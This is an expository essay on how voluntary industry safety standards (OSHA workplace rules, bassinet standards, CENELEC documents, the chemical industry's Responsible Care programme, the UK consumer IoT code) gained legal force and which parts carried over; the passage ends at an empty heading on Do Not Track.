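# How voluntary industry safety standards became law, and which parts carried over

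## How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A voluntary standard is a technical rule that nobody is legally required to follow when it is first published. Such rules cover the walls of storage tanks, the angle of a baby's bassinet, how a laboratory measures the temperature at which a solvent's vapour will ignite, and the records a company keeps of its own safety checks. Governments sometimes codify a standard, which means giving it legal force by copying it, citing it or ordering firms to follow it.

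The joint drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO/IEC (2021), state that a document imposes no obligation by itself, but that legislation or a contract can impose one by referring to it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) similarly defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory".

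### Who writes standards

Professional societies write some of the best-known voluntary standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a code for boilers and pressure vessels, and the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists publishes exposure limits for workplace chemicals. Trade associations write others, such as the American Petroleum Institute's specifications for oil tanks, which go back to the 1950s. All three organisations appear in *Incorporation by reference*, the list of outside documents that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has made part of its general workplace rules.

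Other organisations exist mainly to produce standards. The largest supplier to American regulators is ASTM International, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials. Federal regulations contained 2,230 citations of ASTM standards in January 2012, according to Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age*. That was four times the number for the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which ranked second. ANSI is an umbrella organisation, and its label can also appear on standards from other bodies.

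A text written by a single company, without a standards committee, can also become binding. When the US Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it issues a directive that often requires operators to follow part of the manufacturer's service manual. Bremer explains that the agency cites the manual because its staff might introduce errors if they paraphrased the repair instructions.

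Circular A-119, the federal policy on standards from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, lists the features of the procedure used to develop a consensus standard (OMB, 2016). Interested parties can take part, no single interest dominates, members get notice and time to object, and an impartial appeal is available. The outcome needs general agreement, though not unanimity.

### The parts of a standard

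A standard contains several kinds of text. In a standard for baby bassinets, the scope states which products count as bassinets, and the definitions explain the technical words. A threshold is a number used to decide whether a duty applies or whether a product passes, such as the steepest angle at which the mattress may lie. The test method is the written procedure for measuring that angle, including the equipment, conditions and calculation. Management duties apply to the firm rather than the product, and cover who reviews hazards, who trains staff and what records the firm keeps. Advisory notes offer recommendations, examples and background.

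These parts depend on one another. A threshold means little unless everyone measures the same thing in the same way, so ISO/IEC forbid drafters to use phrases like "sufficiently strong". Drafters also may not specify how long a product should last unless a known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time. ISO/IEC prefer performance requirements to design requirements. In their example of a table, a design requirement would call for four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would state the load and push the table must withstand. For the same reason, they tell drafters to usually leave out the manufacturing process and test the finished product, which makes management duties something of an exception among technical standards.

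American policy also treats the parts of a standard differently. In the circular, OMB advises agencies that terminology, reference units and measurement methods, where they are mainly empirical, ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. Under this advice, an agency would ordinarily review a test method less closely than, for example, a judgement about acceptable risk. OMB excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics from its definition of a standard.

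### "Shall" and "should"

Drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Anyone who departs from a requirement can no longer claim to conform to the standard. A recommendation describes a suitable course without ruling out others. ISO and IEC use this convention, as did the American crane code at issue in *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Co.*, a 1970s court case about OSHA's early rules.

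In the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, Congress gave the Secretary of Labor two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual rulemaking procedure. According to the regulations in eCFR's *Title 29*, a continuously updated online edition of the federal code, the purpose was to put rules in place quickly, using standards that industry already knew and that the people affected had already had a chance to comment on. OSHA adopted a first batch on 29 May 1971, all of it from ANSI and the National Fire Protection Association. It copied many "should" sentences word for word, changed others to "shall", and treated them all as mandatory.

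Employers objected when OSHA treated advisory provisions as mandatory, and they mostly won. In November 1974 a worker at a Utah copper smelter fell from a makeshift scaffold that was more than ten feet high and had no guardrails. ANSI had written that guardrails "should be installed" at that height, but OSHA had changed "should" to "shall". In *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corp* (1977), the Labor Secretary argued that the change was a formality because the Act already required employers to follow every adopted standard. The Tenth Circuit held the guardrail rule invalid because Congress had opened the fast track only to texts on which the people affected had reached substantial agreement, and they had agreed only to a recommendation. A year later another appeals court applied similar reasoning to provisions where OSHA had kept "should", and held that they were only advisory.

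Besides the lost cases, OSHA had a problem with the 1970 Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised serious hazards even where no specific rule exists. The commission that hears OSHA appeals had ruled that the agency could not use the clause against a hazard while an unenforceable "should" provision on the same hazard stayed on the books, so the advice was in effect shielding employers. OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) struck out 153 of the 194 provisions the agency had proposed to revoke.

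The agency kept the other 41, some because employers relied on them for guidance and some because a mandatory rule made no sense without them. For example, the footnote to the table of permitted noise levels explained how to combine several periods of exposure and set the limit of 140 decibels for sudden impact noise. Shell Oil was among those who wrote to defend it. A mandatory limit can therefore depend on an advisory note, and an agency that deletes everything with "should" in it may damage the requirements that remain.

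The same 1984 rule settled the question for documents that OSHA cites without reprinting. Under 29 CFR 1910.6, an incorporated standard has the same force as OSHA's own rules, but only the provisions that its drafting committee made mandatory, with "shall" or similar language, become law.

### The legal routes

Governments have six main ways of giving a voluntary text legal effect. They differ in how tightly the law fixes the content.

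The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is to copy its text into a regulation. OSHA drew its flammable liquids rules from a 1969 fire-protection code and its welding rules from a 1967 ANSI standard (OSHA, 2004). Both sources cited older industry documents, including a 1951 specification for riveted oil tanks, and OSHA adopted those too. It did not move to revoke them until 2004.

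Through incorporation by reference, an agency can make a voluntary standard binding by citing it in a regulation. The standard then has the same legal force as if the agency had printed it there in full. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), for example, regulates bassinets by citing an ASTM standard. The agency must cite a particular edition, the document must be reasonably available to the people it affects, and the Director of the Federal Register must approve each citation. Congress can do the same by statute, as it did with ASTM's toy standard. Bremer reports a rough official estimate that the federal code would be six or seven times as long if it included the full text of every cited document. However, private bodies hold the copyright in many of these standards, so people may have to pay to read the law.

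A government can also recognise the private body that writes standards instead of a particular standard. The US Securities and Exchange Commission does this for the Financial Accounting Standards Board, whose accounting rules American public companies must follow. This kind of recognition also covers standards the body has not yet written.

The presumption of conformity, the main European method, gives firms more freedom. EU legislation sets out broad safety requirements, and the Commission asks a European standards organisation to work out the detail. The organisation has a month to accept or decline. If the finished standard satisfies the requirements it was meant to cover, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It then works as a harmonised standard, which means authorities presume that a product built to it complies with the corresponding parts of the law. A toy maker who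 follows the European toy standard, EN 71, gets this presumption, but may instead use another design and show compliance some other way.

A standard has even less legal force when it is accepted only as evidence. OSHA cited ANSI's "should" provisions to prove that an industry recognised a hazard, until the appeals commission stopped the practice. The provisions helped to show that the employer had breached an existing duty, but they did not create a new one.

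Finally, a legislature can require a firm to write its own plan and then hold the firm to it, as California does with the safety frameworks of large AI developers. A firm that ignores its plan breaks the law, just as it would by ignoring a rule copied into law from a voluntary standard. This method comes last because the firm chooses most of the plan's content and can change it within any limits the legislature has set.

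### The American preference for consensus standards

In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress told US federal agencies to use consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be inconsistent with law or "otherwise impractical". An agency that writes its own standard when a suitable consensus standard exists must report its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB had first proposed this policy in 1976 as Circular A-119, and the 1995 Act turned part of the circular into statute.

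Bremer interviewed officials at a dozen federal agencies, and all said that without private standards organisations their agencies would lack the time, money and expertise to do their work. Enforcement also costs less where firms already follow the standard. In the 1970s many suspected that private committees wrote standards in secret and gave little thought to the public interest. Bremer credits the threat of mandatory regulation with pushing those committees to open up.

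The preference binds agencies less than the wording of the Act suggests. OMB defines "impractical" to include any standard that would fail to serve the agency's needs or would be less useful than another. "Use" includes adopting a standard in part. Where no consensus standard is suitable, agencies should consider other widely used standards, whoever wrote them. An agency has to begin with the private text or explain why it did not, but it has wide freedom to decide how much of that text to keep.

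### Kept, changed, dropped, added

Because a government has that much freedom to alter a voluntary standard, saying that the standard "became law" leaves out most of what happened to it. A better account separates four outcomes. The government can keep a part of the text as written, change it, drop it, or add something the voluntary text lacked.

American regulators have changed some parts of voluntary standards for baby products and dropped others when making them mandatory. When CPSC (2013) made ASTM's bassinet standard mandatory, it clarified the scope and changed the criterion for passing a mattress flatness test. It had earlier proposed adding a flatness test for segmented mattresses and a stability requirement for removable beds, neither of which was in the 2012 edition. ASTM's standard for small cribs also covers play yards, and CPSC (2025) describes a small-crib rule that excludes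 the sections that apply only to play yards.

The bassinet rule later moved from "changed" to "kept". In December 2025 the agency replaced the 2013 edition, and this time it adopted ASTM's text without modification (CPSC, *Safety Standard for Bassinets and Cradles*, 2025). Retail Consumer Products Law's *CPSC Finalizes 2025 Bassinets and Cradles Safety Standard* (2025) attributes this to close work between the agency's staff and ASTM's on the new edition. "Kept" means only that the two texts match, and they may match because the regulator got what it wanted into the voluntary standard before adopting it.

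## How often voluntary standards have become law

Voluntary standards have become law thousands of times in the United States alone. Nobody knows what share of all voluntary standards that represents, because the official counts measure different things and most omit the standards that stayed voluntary. The share varies widely by field. Almost all American accounting standards bind listed companies, while governments have written only a few internet standards into law.

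### Federal regulations in the United States

The fullest American count is the *Standards Incorporated by Reference (SIBR) Database*, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the standards that federal agencies have incorporated by reference. In August 2026 it held 20,071 records covering 8,463 unique standards. A standard can have several records because several agencies may cite it, or one agency may cite it in several rules. The number of unique standards is therefore the better measure of how many have become law, while the number of records gives a rough idea of how often agencies have relied on them.

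NIST's database omits the Federal Aviation Administration's airworthiness directives, the procedures pilots follow when landing by instruments, and federal approvals of state air-quality plans. Most of this material has little to do with voluntary standards, but the missing directives matter because they are a common way for one company's text to become law. NIST also warns that the data may contain errors or be incomplete.

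As late as 1978, the federal government does not seem to have had a list of the voluntary standards incorporated in its rules. In *Federal Agency Interaction with Private Standard-Setting Organizations in Health and Safety Regulation* (1978), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked the Office of the Federal Register to promptly find out which standards those were.

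In 2013, Bremer put the number of standards incorporations in the federal code at more than 9,500. The 2026 total of 20,071 records suggests that agencies doubled their use of standards in thirteen years, though some of the increase may come from more complete records.

A citation also shows little about how much of a standard became law, so a count of citations gives a borrowed test method the same weight as a complete safety code. In *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), the political scientist Ross Cheit writes that the federal highway safety agency took test methods and other technical matters from the Society of Automotive Engineers but decided the basic safety questions itself.

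Federal figures also leave out states, cities and counties, where private codes have had some of their widest legal effects. When Cheit was writing, more than 1,600 communities across the southern United States had adopted codes from one private building-code organisation, and more than 2,500 jurisdictions had adopted the Uniform Plumbing Code. Another organisation published fourteen codes that together referred to nearly 1,000 outside standards, so a city that adopted all fourteen could bring hundreds of standards into local law at once.

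How often voluntary standards for consumer products became law depended on the level of government. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private organisation that tests and certifies products, had more than 500 published safety standards in the mid-1980s. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission had 21 in 1984, many inherited from older statutes. The two bodies' work hardly overlapped, so UL's standards almost never became law through the Commission, but cities often made them binding through their building codes.

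An American percentage would also need a total for all voluntary standards. The National Bureau of Standards estimated in 1983 that about 420 organisations outside government maintained 32,000 of them. Dividing 8,463 by 32,000 (26%) does not give the share that became law, because the two numbers are 43 years apart and cover different sets of documents. The 1983 estimate covered standards that American organisations were then maintaining, whereas federal rules can also cite international standards and old editions that the publisher has since replaced.

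Most of the 32,000 standards were unlikely to become law because they covered matters such as the sizes of screw threads or whether one firm's batteries fitted another firm's torches. The Diamond Walnut Growers had standards for the size and colour of walnuts in their shells. Cheit estimated that only a small portion, at least 1,000 standards, had serious implications for the public interest. ANSI classed about 900 of its 8,500 approved standards as concerning safety and health, on subjects ranging from accident monitoring in nuclear reactors to Christmas tree lights. That count left out building codes and many standards written for insurers.

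The choice of total therefore matters more than the precision of the count. A percentage of all 32,000 would partly reflect governments' lack of interest in regulating things like walnuts. A percentage of the thousand or so important standards would be more useful, but someone would first have to match each one to the federal, state and local rules that cite it.

### The European figures

By the end of 2025, CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology, had offered 1,136 of its 8,202 documents, or 14%, for citation in the EU's Official Journal. Both counts come from the same source. The percentage does not cover the two other standards bodies that the EU recognises, ETSI and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). CEN had 18,966 current documents at the same date.

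The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, points out that the Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it. The number of standards with legal effect may therefore be lower than the number offered.

CENELEC's total also includes 329 technical reports, specifications and workshop agreements, which are not full standards. Leaving them out barely changes the 14%. CEN's total includes 17,061 European Standards and 1,905 other documents.

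More importantly, the percentage does not show how often an existing voluntary standard later gained legal effect. According to CEN and CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), a standard can be cited only if the Commission has formally requested it, so most of the standards offered for citation began with a regulator's request. Cited standards also remain formally optional, whereas an American rule that incorporates a standard usually makes it mandatory.

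Many of the European texts nevertheless began as voluntary international standards. CENELEC reports that 75% of its portfolio is identical to standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and that another 6% is based on them. When it changes an IEC text, it usually makes the health and safety provisions stricter. A European standard can therefore be a response to the Commission's request and also a nearly unchanged copy of a text that an international committee wrote for industry. CENELEC does not break down the 1,136 offered documents by origin, so one cannot tell from its figures how many are near copies of IEC texts.

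### Four fields compared

#### Chemical limits

In 1971, OSHA made binding about 400 of the workplace chemical limits recommended by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), working from the group's 1968 edition. By the mid-1980s, ACGIH's list covered about 600 chemicals, according to Cheit, so the limits adopted in 1971 equaled about two-thirds of it. They made up a larger share of the 1968 edition, which was shorter. The percentage will fall as long as ACGIH keeps adding chemicals and OSHA does not.

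#### Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to exchange data, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes standards for web pages. The numbering of the IETF's document series passed 9,000 in 2021, but the series includes experiments and background papers, so it contains far fewer standards. Governments have cited few documents from either body, and the main examples cover caller authentication and web accessibility. Most internet protocols spread because equipment that does not use them cannot communicate with other equipment, so governments have little reason to require them.

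#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses voluntary standards heavily but seldom makes them compulsory. Its *Recognized Consensus Standards* database has more than a thousand entries. For each listed standard, the agency will accept a manufacturer's declaration of conformity, a statement that the device meets the standard. A manufacturer can use a recognised standard to support part of an application, or submit other evidence instead.

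FDA has had the power to issue binding performance standards for devices since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The one clear example of its use is the 1997 rule on electrode lead wires (21 CFR part 898). These wires connect electrodes on a patient's skin to a monitor. Some ended in bare metal pins, and patients, including children, had died after someone plugged the pins into a live power source. FDA required the connectors to meet only one subclause of the IEC's voluntary general safety standard for medical electrical equipment.

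The count of one depends on what qualifies. FDA also enforces mandatory standards for X-ray machines, lasers and other products that emit radiation, under a separate law from 1968. Its requirements for testing hearing aids and tampons come mainly from labelling rules. Counting every device regulation that borrows a measurement from a voluntary standard would give a higher total, but one still small compared with the list of recognised standards.

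#### Accounting standards

The share of voluntary standards that became binding is highest in accounting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has recognised the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board since 1973. The Board issued 168 numbered statements before it reorganised its rules into a single codification in 2009, and nearly all of the statements applied to listed companies while they were in force. The share is high because the Commission recognised the Board in a single decision and did not have to adopt each statement separately. However, most American companies are not listed, and no general federal law requires them to follow the Board's standards. Many countries have also made international accounting standards binding, again mostly for listed companies.

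The table brings these counts together. Where the numerator and the denominator come from different years, the date column gives both.

| Field | Standards with legal effect | Standards available | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal regulations, all fields | 8,463 unique standards cited | No current total; about 32,000 private US standards in 1983 | August 2026; 1983 | Binding as far as the rule requires |
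| CENELEC standards | 1,136 offered for citation | 8,202 documents | End of 2025 | Optional; presumption of conformity once cited |
| US workplace chemical limits | About 400 | About 600 chemicals | 1971; mid-1980s | Binding on employers |
| Internet standards | A few | More than 9,000 numbered IETF documents, many of them not standards; W3C standards are extra | 2021 for the IETF | Binding on the firms or public bodies each law covers |
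| US medical devices | One performance standard under the 1976 law | More than 1,000 recognised standards | 1997; 2026 | The lead-wire rule is binding; recognised standards are optional |
| US accounting standards | Nearly all | 168 numbered statements | 1973 to 2009 | Binding on listed companies |

### Why the counts do not add up to one rate

The rows of the table use different units. ASME's boiler code filled 24 volumes when Cheit described it, while a safety standard for farm equipment took up one page, and each could count as one standard. Government rules are even harder to divide into standards because the federal code does not mark where one ends and the next begins. By one count that Cheit cites, 850 pages of nuclear safety regulations contained about 350 standards.

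Counting only active standards also makes the share with legal effect look higher than it would be among all standards ever written. CENELEC had 7,691 active standards at the end of 2023 and published 825 more over the next two years, but had only 7,873 at the end of 2025. About 640 must have dropped out of the count, which excludes withdrawn standards. New editions probably replaced many of these, but others may have failed.

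In American regulations the distortion can go in the opposite direction, because a standard may stay in the federal code long after those who wrote it have abandoned it. Cheit describes some of the private standards that OSHA adopted in its early years as essentially defunct, though they were still law. Company documents are even harder to trace. The 1983 estimate relied on information that standards organisations submitted about themselves, so a code that one firm wrote and later dropped probably would not have appeared in it.

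In a 1977 article in the Cato Institute's archive, the lawyer Philip Harter traced most of OSHA's first rules to minimum requirements for government contractors and, more importantly in his view, to industry consensus standards. The fast track for adopting consensus standards lasted only two years, so an average over several decades would hide this burst of adoption and overstate how often OSHA adopted standards in an ordinary year.

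Some standards shape government policy without appearing in any regulation. Harter (1979), in *Regulatory Use of Standards*, lists several ways an agency can use a private standard. The agency can adopt the text outright, use it as the starting point for its own rule, treat it as guidance, or decide not to regulate because the standard is already adequate. A database of citations will include outright adoption by reference but will usually miss the other uses.

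In 1978, the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that agencies consider not regulating an industry if its voluntary standard was adequate and firms were substantially complying with it. The agency was supposed to publish its decision and later check that the standard still worked. Under that policy, a standard could stay out of the law because it was adequate, so a low rate of codification would not show that governments had found voluntary standards inadequate or ignored them.

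Commercial pressure can also make a standard hard to avoid. Cheit found that gas utilities generally refused to install or service appliances not certified to the American Gas Association's standards. Large retailers such as J. C. Penney wrote private safety standards into their purchase orders. A manufacturer could face much the same choice as under a regulation, even though a count of laws would not include the standard.

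### What earlier studies can show

Researchers began to study the subject systematically in the late 1970s, but mostly to answer other questions. Robert Hamilton wrote a report for ACUS in 1978 on the role of private standards in federal safety and health rules, and published it in the *Texas Law Review* that November. According to the foreword to Harter, Hamilton aimed to advise agencies on using private standards, and his report was meant to support formal recommendations.

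ACUS then recommended that agencies judge each standard separately, asking how well firms had complied, how many people had been injured by products that met the standard, and which interests had voted against it. It noted that some committees had worked without accident data, and that consumers, employees and small businesses often lacked effective representation. Like OMB's 2016 circular, it advised lighter scrutiny of definitions and test methods. If agencies followed this advice, the standards that reached the federal code had passed a review that favoured clear, enforceable texts and measurement methods, so they were not a random sample of voluntary standards.

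Harter prepared his report for the National Bureau of Standards to help private committees write standards that regulators could use. He said that limited time and money had made it more of a survey and abstract analysis than he would have liked. He called for more empirical work, including comparisons of the information behind private standards with the information agencies gathered in similar situations.

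Cheit compared four pairs of public and private safety standards, covering grain elevators, woodstoves, gas space heaters, and fire protection on aircraft. He conducted 72 detailed interviews and attended a meeting of a private committee that was revising its grain elevator standard. The government rules were generally stricter, but he found enough exceptions to reject the idea that private standards are always weak.

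The voluntary standards for grain elevators and woodstoves don't fit easily into a yes-or-no count of which standards became law. Grain dust explodes when a dense cloud of it meets a spark, and explosions in American grain facilities killed 146 people between 1976 and 1987. The National Fire Protection Association had written a standard for grain elevators more than fifty years before OSHA considered one. Some of its technical provisions were surprisingly strict, but it concentrated on preventing sparks and avoided meaningful control of the dust. OSHA spent almost ten years on a more demanding rule that filled this gap. For woodstoves, the Consumer Product Safety Commission left UL's product standard in place and added a labelling requirement.

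Cheit did not claim that his four pairs were representative. Public and private standards seldom covered the same subject, so he had few pairs to choose from. He picked private organisations with the best reputations and excluded trade associations, which he considered the least likely to serve the public. He also wanted each public standard to have some independence from its private counterpart. This excluded the clearest examples of codification, rules that were simply private standards with legal force, such as the federal mobile home standard, which the National Fire Protection Association had originally written.

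Most histories of individual regulations have the opposite bias, because an author who starts with a rule and looks for its source will find only the voluntary standards that became law. To measure the rate, a researcher would have to start with a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as the 1983 directory, and track what happened to every standard on it.

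## What prompts governments to codify, and when voluntary codes delay law

Governments usually codify a voluntary standard after a disaster, after finding that too few firms follow it, or when firms ask for a rule that will also bind their competitors. Critics of voluntary codes suspect that companies write them to delay or prevent legislation. A code can delay legislation for a few years and still supply the text of the eventual law.

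### Disasters, deadlines and requests from industry

In 1998 a toddler named Danny Keysar died in Chicago when a portable crib folded up around his neck, five years after its manufacturer recalled it. Congress named part of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 after him, and that part required CPSC to write rules for cribs, bassinets and other infant products, covering at least two kinds of product every six months. Each rule had to be substantially the same as the voluntary standard, or stricter where that would further reduce the risk of injury. CPSC issued its 2013 bassinet rule under this requirement.

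A deadline like this affects a rule's content as well as its timing. An agency that must finish two rules in six months has little time to invent test methods, so it has good reason to start from a text that already has some. The process-safety rule for American chemical plants also followed a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

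However, ten years passed between Danny Keysar's death and the statute. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. That September, The New York Times reported that the largest American toy makers had asked the federal government to require safety testing for all toys sold in the country. Careful firms had a reason to ask, because parents who cannot tell a safe toy from a dangerous one may avoid both. As King and Lenox (2000) put it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, members of an industry are often "tarred by the same brush". A mandatory test also imposes the same costs on competitors who would otherwise skip it.

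The recalls, the toy makers' request and the Act came within about eighteen months, so the order of events cannot show whether the recalls or the request led Congress to act. Histories of regulation also tend to omit disasters that were not followed by a law.

### When a regulator must defer to a voluntary standard

Voluntary standards sometimes delay regulation because a statute requires the regulator to defer to them. Since 1981, Congress has required CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard for a consumer product, rather than write its own, if the standard would adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to substantially comply. CPSC must decide both questions before it can regulate, so the causal link between the voluntary standard and the delay is unusually clear. The 2008 Act let CPSC make its rules for infant products without meeting this test.

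The 1981 condition also gives an industry a reason to write an adequate standard and follow it. If surveys show that many firms ignore the standard, the condition no longer blocks regulation.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Most voluntary codes have no such protection in statute, so they can delay law only through politics. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry launched in October 1989 after a decade of falling public trust. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The trade association behind the programme, now called the American Chemistry Council, was founded in 1872 to protect its members from harmful regulation. It required its members to take part in Responsible Care.

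Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies. It consisted almost entirely of management duties. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no threshold, so firms chose their own targets. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met the requirement by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The programme did not require outside checks. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

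King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal register in which factories report their toxic releases. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and used the difference between actual and predicted emissions to judge how well the firm managed the plant. The sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, of which 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

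Members tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and also dirtier than others in the same line of business. In the simpler of two statistical models, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that estimate relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster than other firms. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period. The decline sped up after 1990 only among non-members, perhaps because the programme drew public attention to them.

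Firms that join a programme may differ from others in unrecorded ways. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by predicting a firm's membership from facts that should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. In an earlier manuscript, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they give the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey. Local pressure over that plant might make the whole company more likely to join, but would not directly cause Dow to cut pollution at a plant in Louisiana.

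Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals roughly four years of lost progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. In the earlier manuscript, which covered 2,735 plants, they found no average reduction in pollution relative to plant size, and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. Their method also assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper for the firm to clean up another.

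The programme may have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents at 2,963 plants over the same years. One possible reason is that an explosion is expensive for the firm even if nobody enforces the code.

#### Outside certification

From 2005 the association required every member to have its management system certified by outside auditors. The auditors checked whether a firm had procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but did not certify that its emissions were below any particular level.

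Certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

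In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King wrote that the more successful voluntary programmes often use outsiders to check compliance, and that effective ones discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or pressure from campaign groups. Certification brought outside auditors to Responsible Care, but they still had no emissions limit to check against.

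The American nuclear industry's programme had much stronger backing. According to King and Lenox, the industry's association twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. A voluntary code may therefore work better when a regulator can act on what the industry finds.

#### Whether the programme delayed legislation

Studies of pollution and accidents cannot show whether Responsible Care held off legislation, but there is some evidence that this was its purpose. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used previously confidential trade association documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

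If that was the aim, the timing suggests limited success. Major amendments to the Clean Air Act became law in November 1990, thirteen months after the launch. According to Phillips (2006), laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. Regulation might have grown even faster without Responsible Care, but there is no way to observe the same industry without the programme.

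### Experiments on support for regulation

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports an experiment that varied what voters, environmental activists and government officials learned about a voluntary programme, then asked whether they still wanted a law. This design can show whether voluntary programmes cause a change in support for law or merely precede it. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

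That condition is hard to meet. In 1996, Responsible Care's members made up only about a tenth of the firms in King and Lenox's sample, though they owned about a third of the plants. A small programme might reduce demand for a law less than the strongest experimental results suggest.

The experiments give good evidence that a voluntary programme can weaken support for regulation, including among officials. However, they measured opinions and did not follow the progress of any bill, so they do not show whether the change is large enough to stop a law or lasts long enough to delay one.

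A voluntary code can be useful even when it delays a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) cites research suggesting that self-regulation can be cheaper than public regulation. The article adds that self-regulation may bring smaller benefits than a law would, and that these benefits depend on firms making a genuine effort.

### Connected devices in the United Kingdom

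In October 2016 attackers used the Mirai malware to take over large numbers of internet-connected cameras, routers and other devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. They directed traffic from the devices at other computers and knocked major websites offline. The British government began a review that December. It first wanted manufacturers to regulate themselves, and in October 2018 it published a voluntary code developed with industry, the *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security*. "IoT" stands for the internet of things, meaning everyday objects that connect to the internet.

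The code had 13 guidelines. The first three covered default passwords, the reporting of security flaws, and software updates. Others concerned encryption, personal data, power cuts and ease of installation. In February 2019 the standards body ETSI published a technical specification based on the code.

By May 2019, less than seven months after the government published its voluntary code, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) was proposing legislation because many products still had serious weaknesses. DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) supported the case by citing a finding that more than 90% of 331 manufacturers lacked an adequate programme for handling reports of security flaws. However, the finding came from a review in 2018, the same year as the code, so it shows how poor practice was at about that time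 and cannot show how firms responded to the code.

Pressure for a law also began before the code was final. The *Government response to the Secure by Design informal consultation* reported that respondents to a spring 2018 consultation on the draft strongly supported some form of regulation. Better evidence that voluntary uptake had failed came later, when the *Government response to the call for views on consumer connected product legislation* reported that parts of the industry still used universal default passwords despite the code.

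Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. They made parts of the first three guidelines binding.

| Subject | Voluntary code, 2018 | Law in force since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique to each device, with no reset to a universal factory default | Ban on universal defaults kept; changed to allow passwords that users set themselves; ban on easily guessed patterns added |
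| Security flaws | A public contact for reports, and timely action on them | Public contact kept; timely action dropped; duty added to say when people who report flaws will hear back |
| Updates | Timely updates, and a published minimum period of support with reasons for its length | Published minimum period kept; timely updates and reasons dropped |

DCMS's *Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals regarding consumer Internet of Things* (2019) gives several reasons for making only three of the code's 13 guidelines binding. Making all 13 binding would have placed a heavy burden on manufacturers, especially small ones, and DCMS wanted basic protections quickly. The three were also easier to test, since a product either met them or did not. Checking whether a device had as few "exposed attack surfaces" as possible, for example, would be harder. The code had already prioritized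 the three because they were expected to bring the largest short-term security benefits.

Data protection law already covered some of what DCMS left out, since it overlapped with several guidelines, including those on personal data and secure communication.

Some respondents wanted more of the code to become law, and one warned DCMS of "a race to the bottom" if firms pursued only the three mandatory requirements. For example, a manufacturer has to publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, but the law does not specify its length. DCMS said it would add further guidelines in stages, but it had added none when the law took effect.

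Seven and a half years passed between the Mirai attack and the binding rules. The voluntary code may have delayed the rules at first, because the government tried persuasion before legislation. It may also have saved drafting time by giving officials a text that industry already knew. The dates don't show which effect was larger.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

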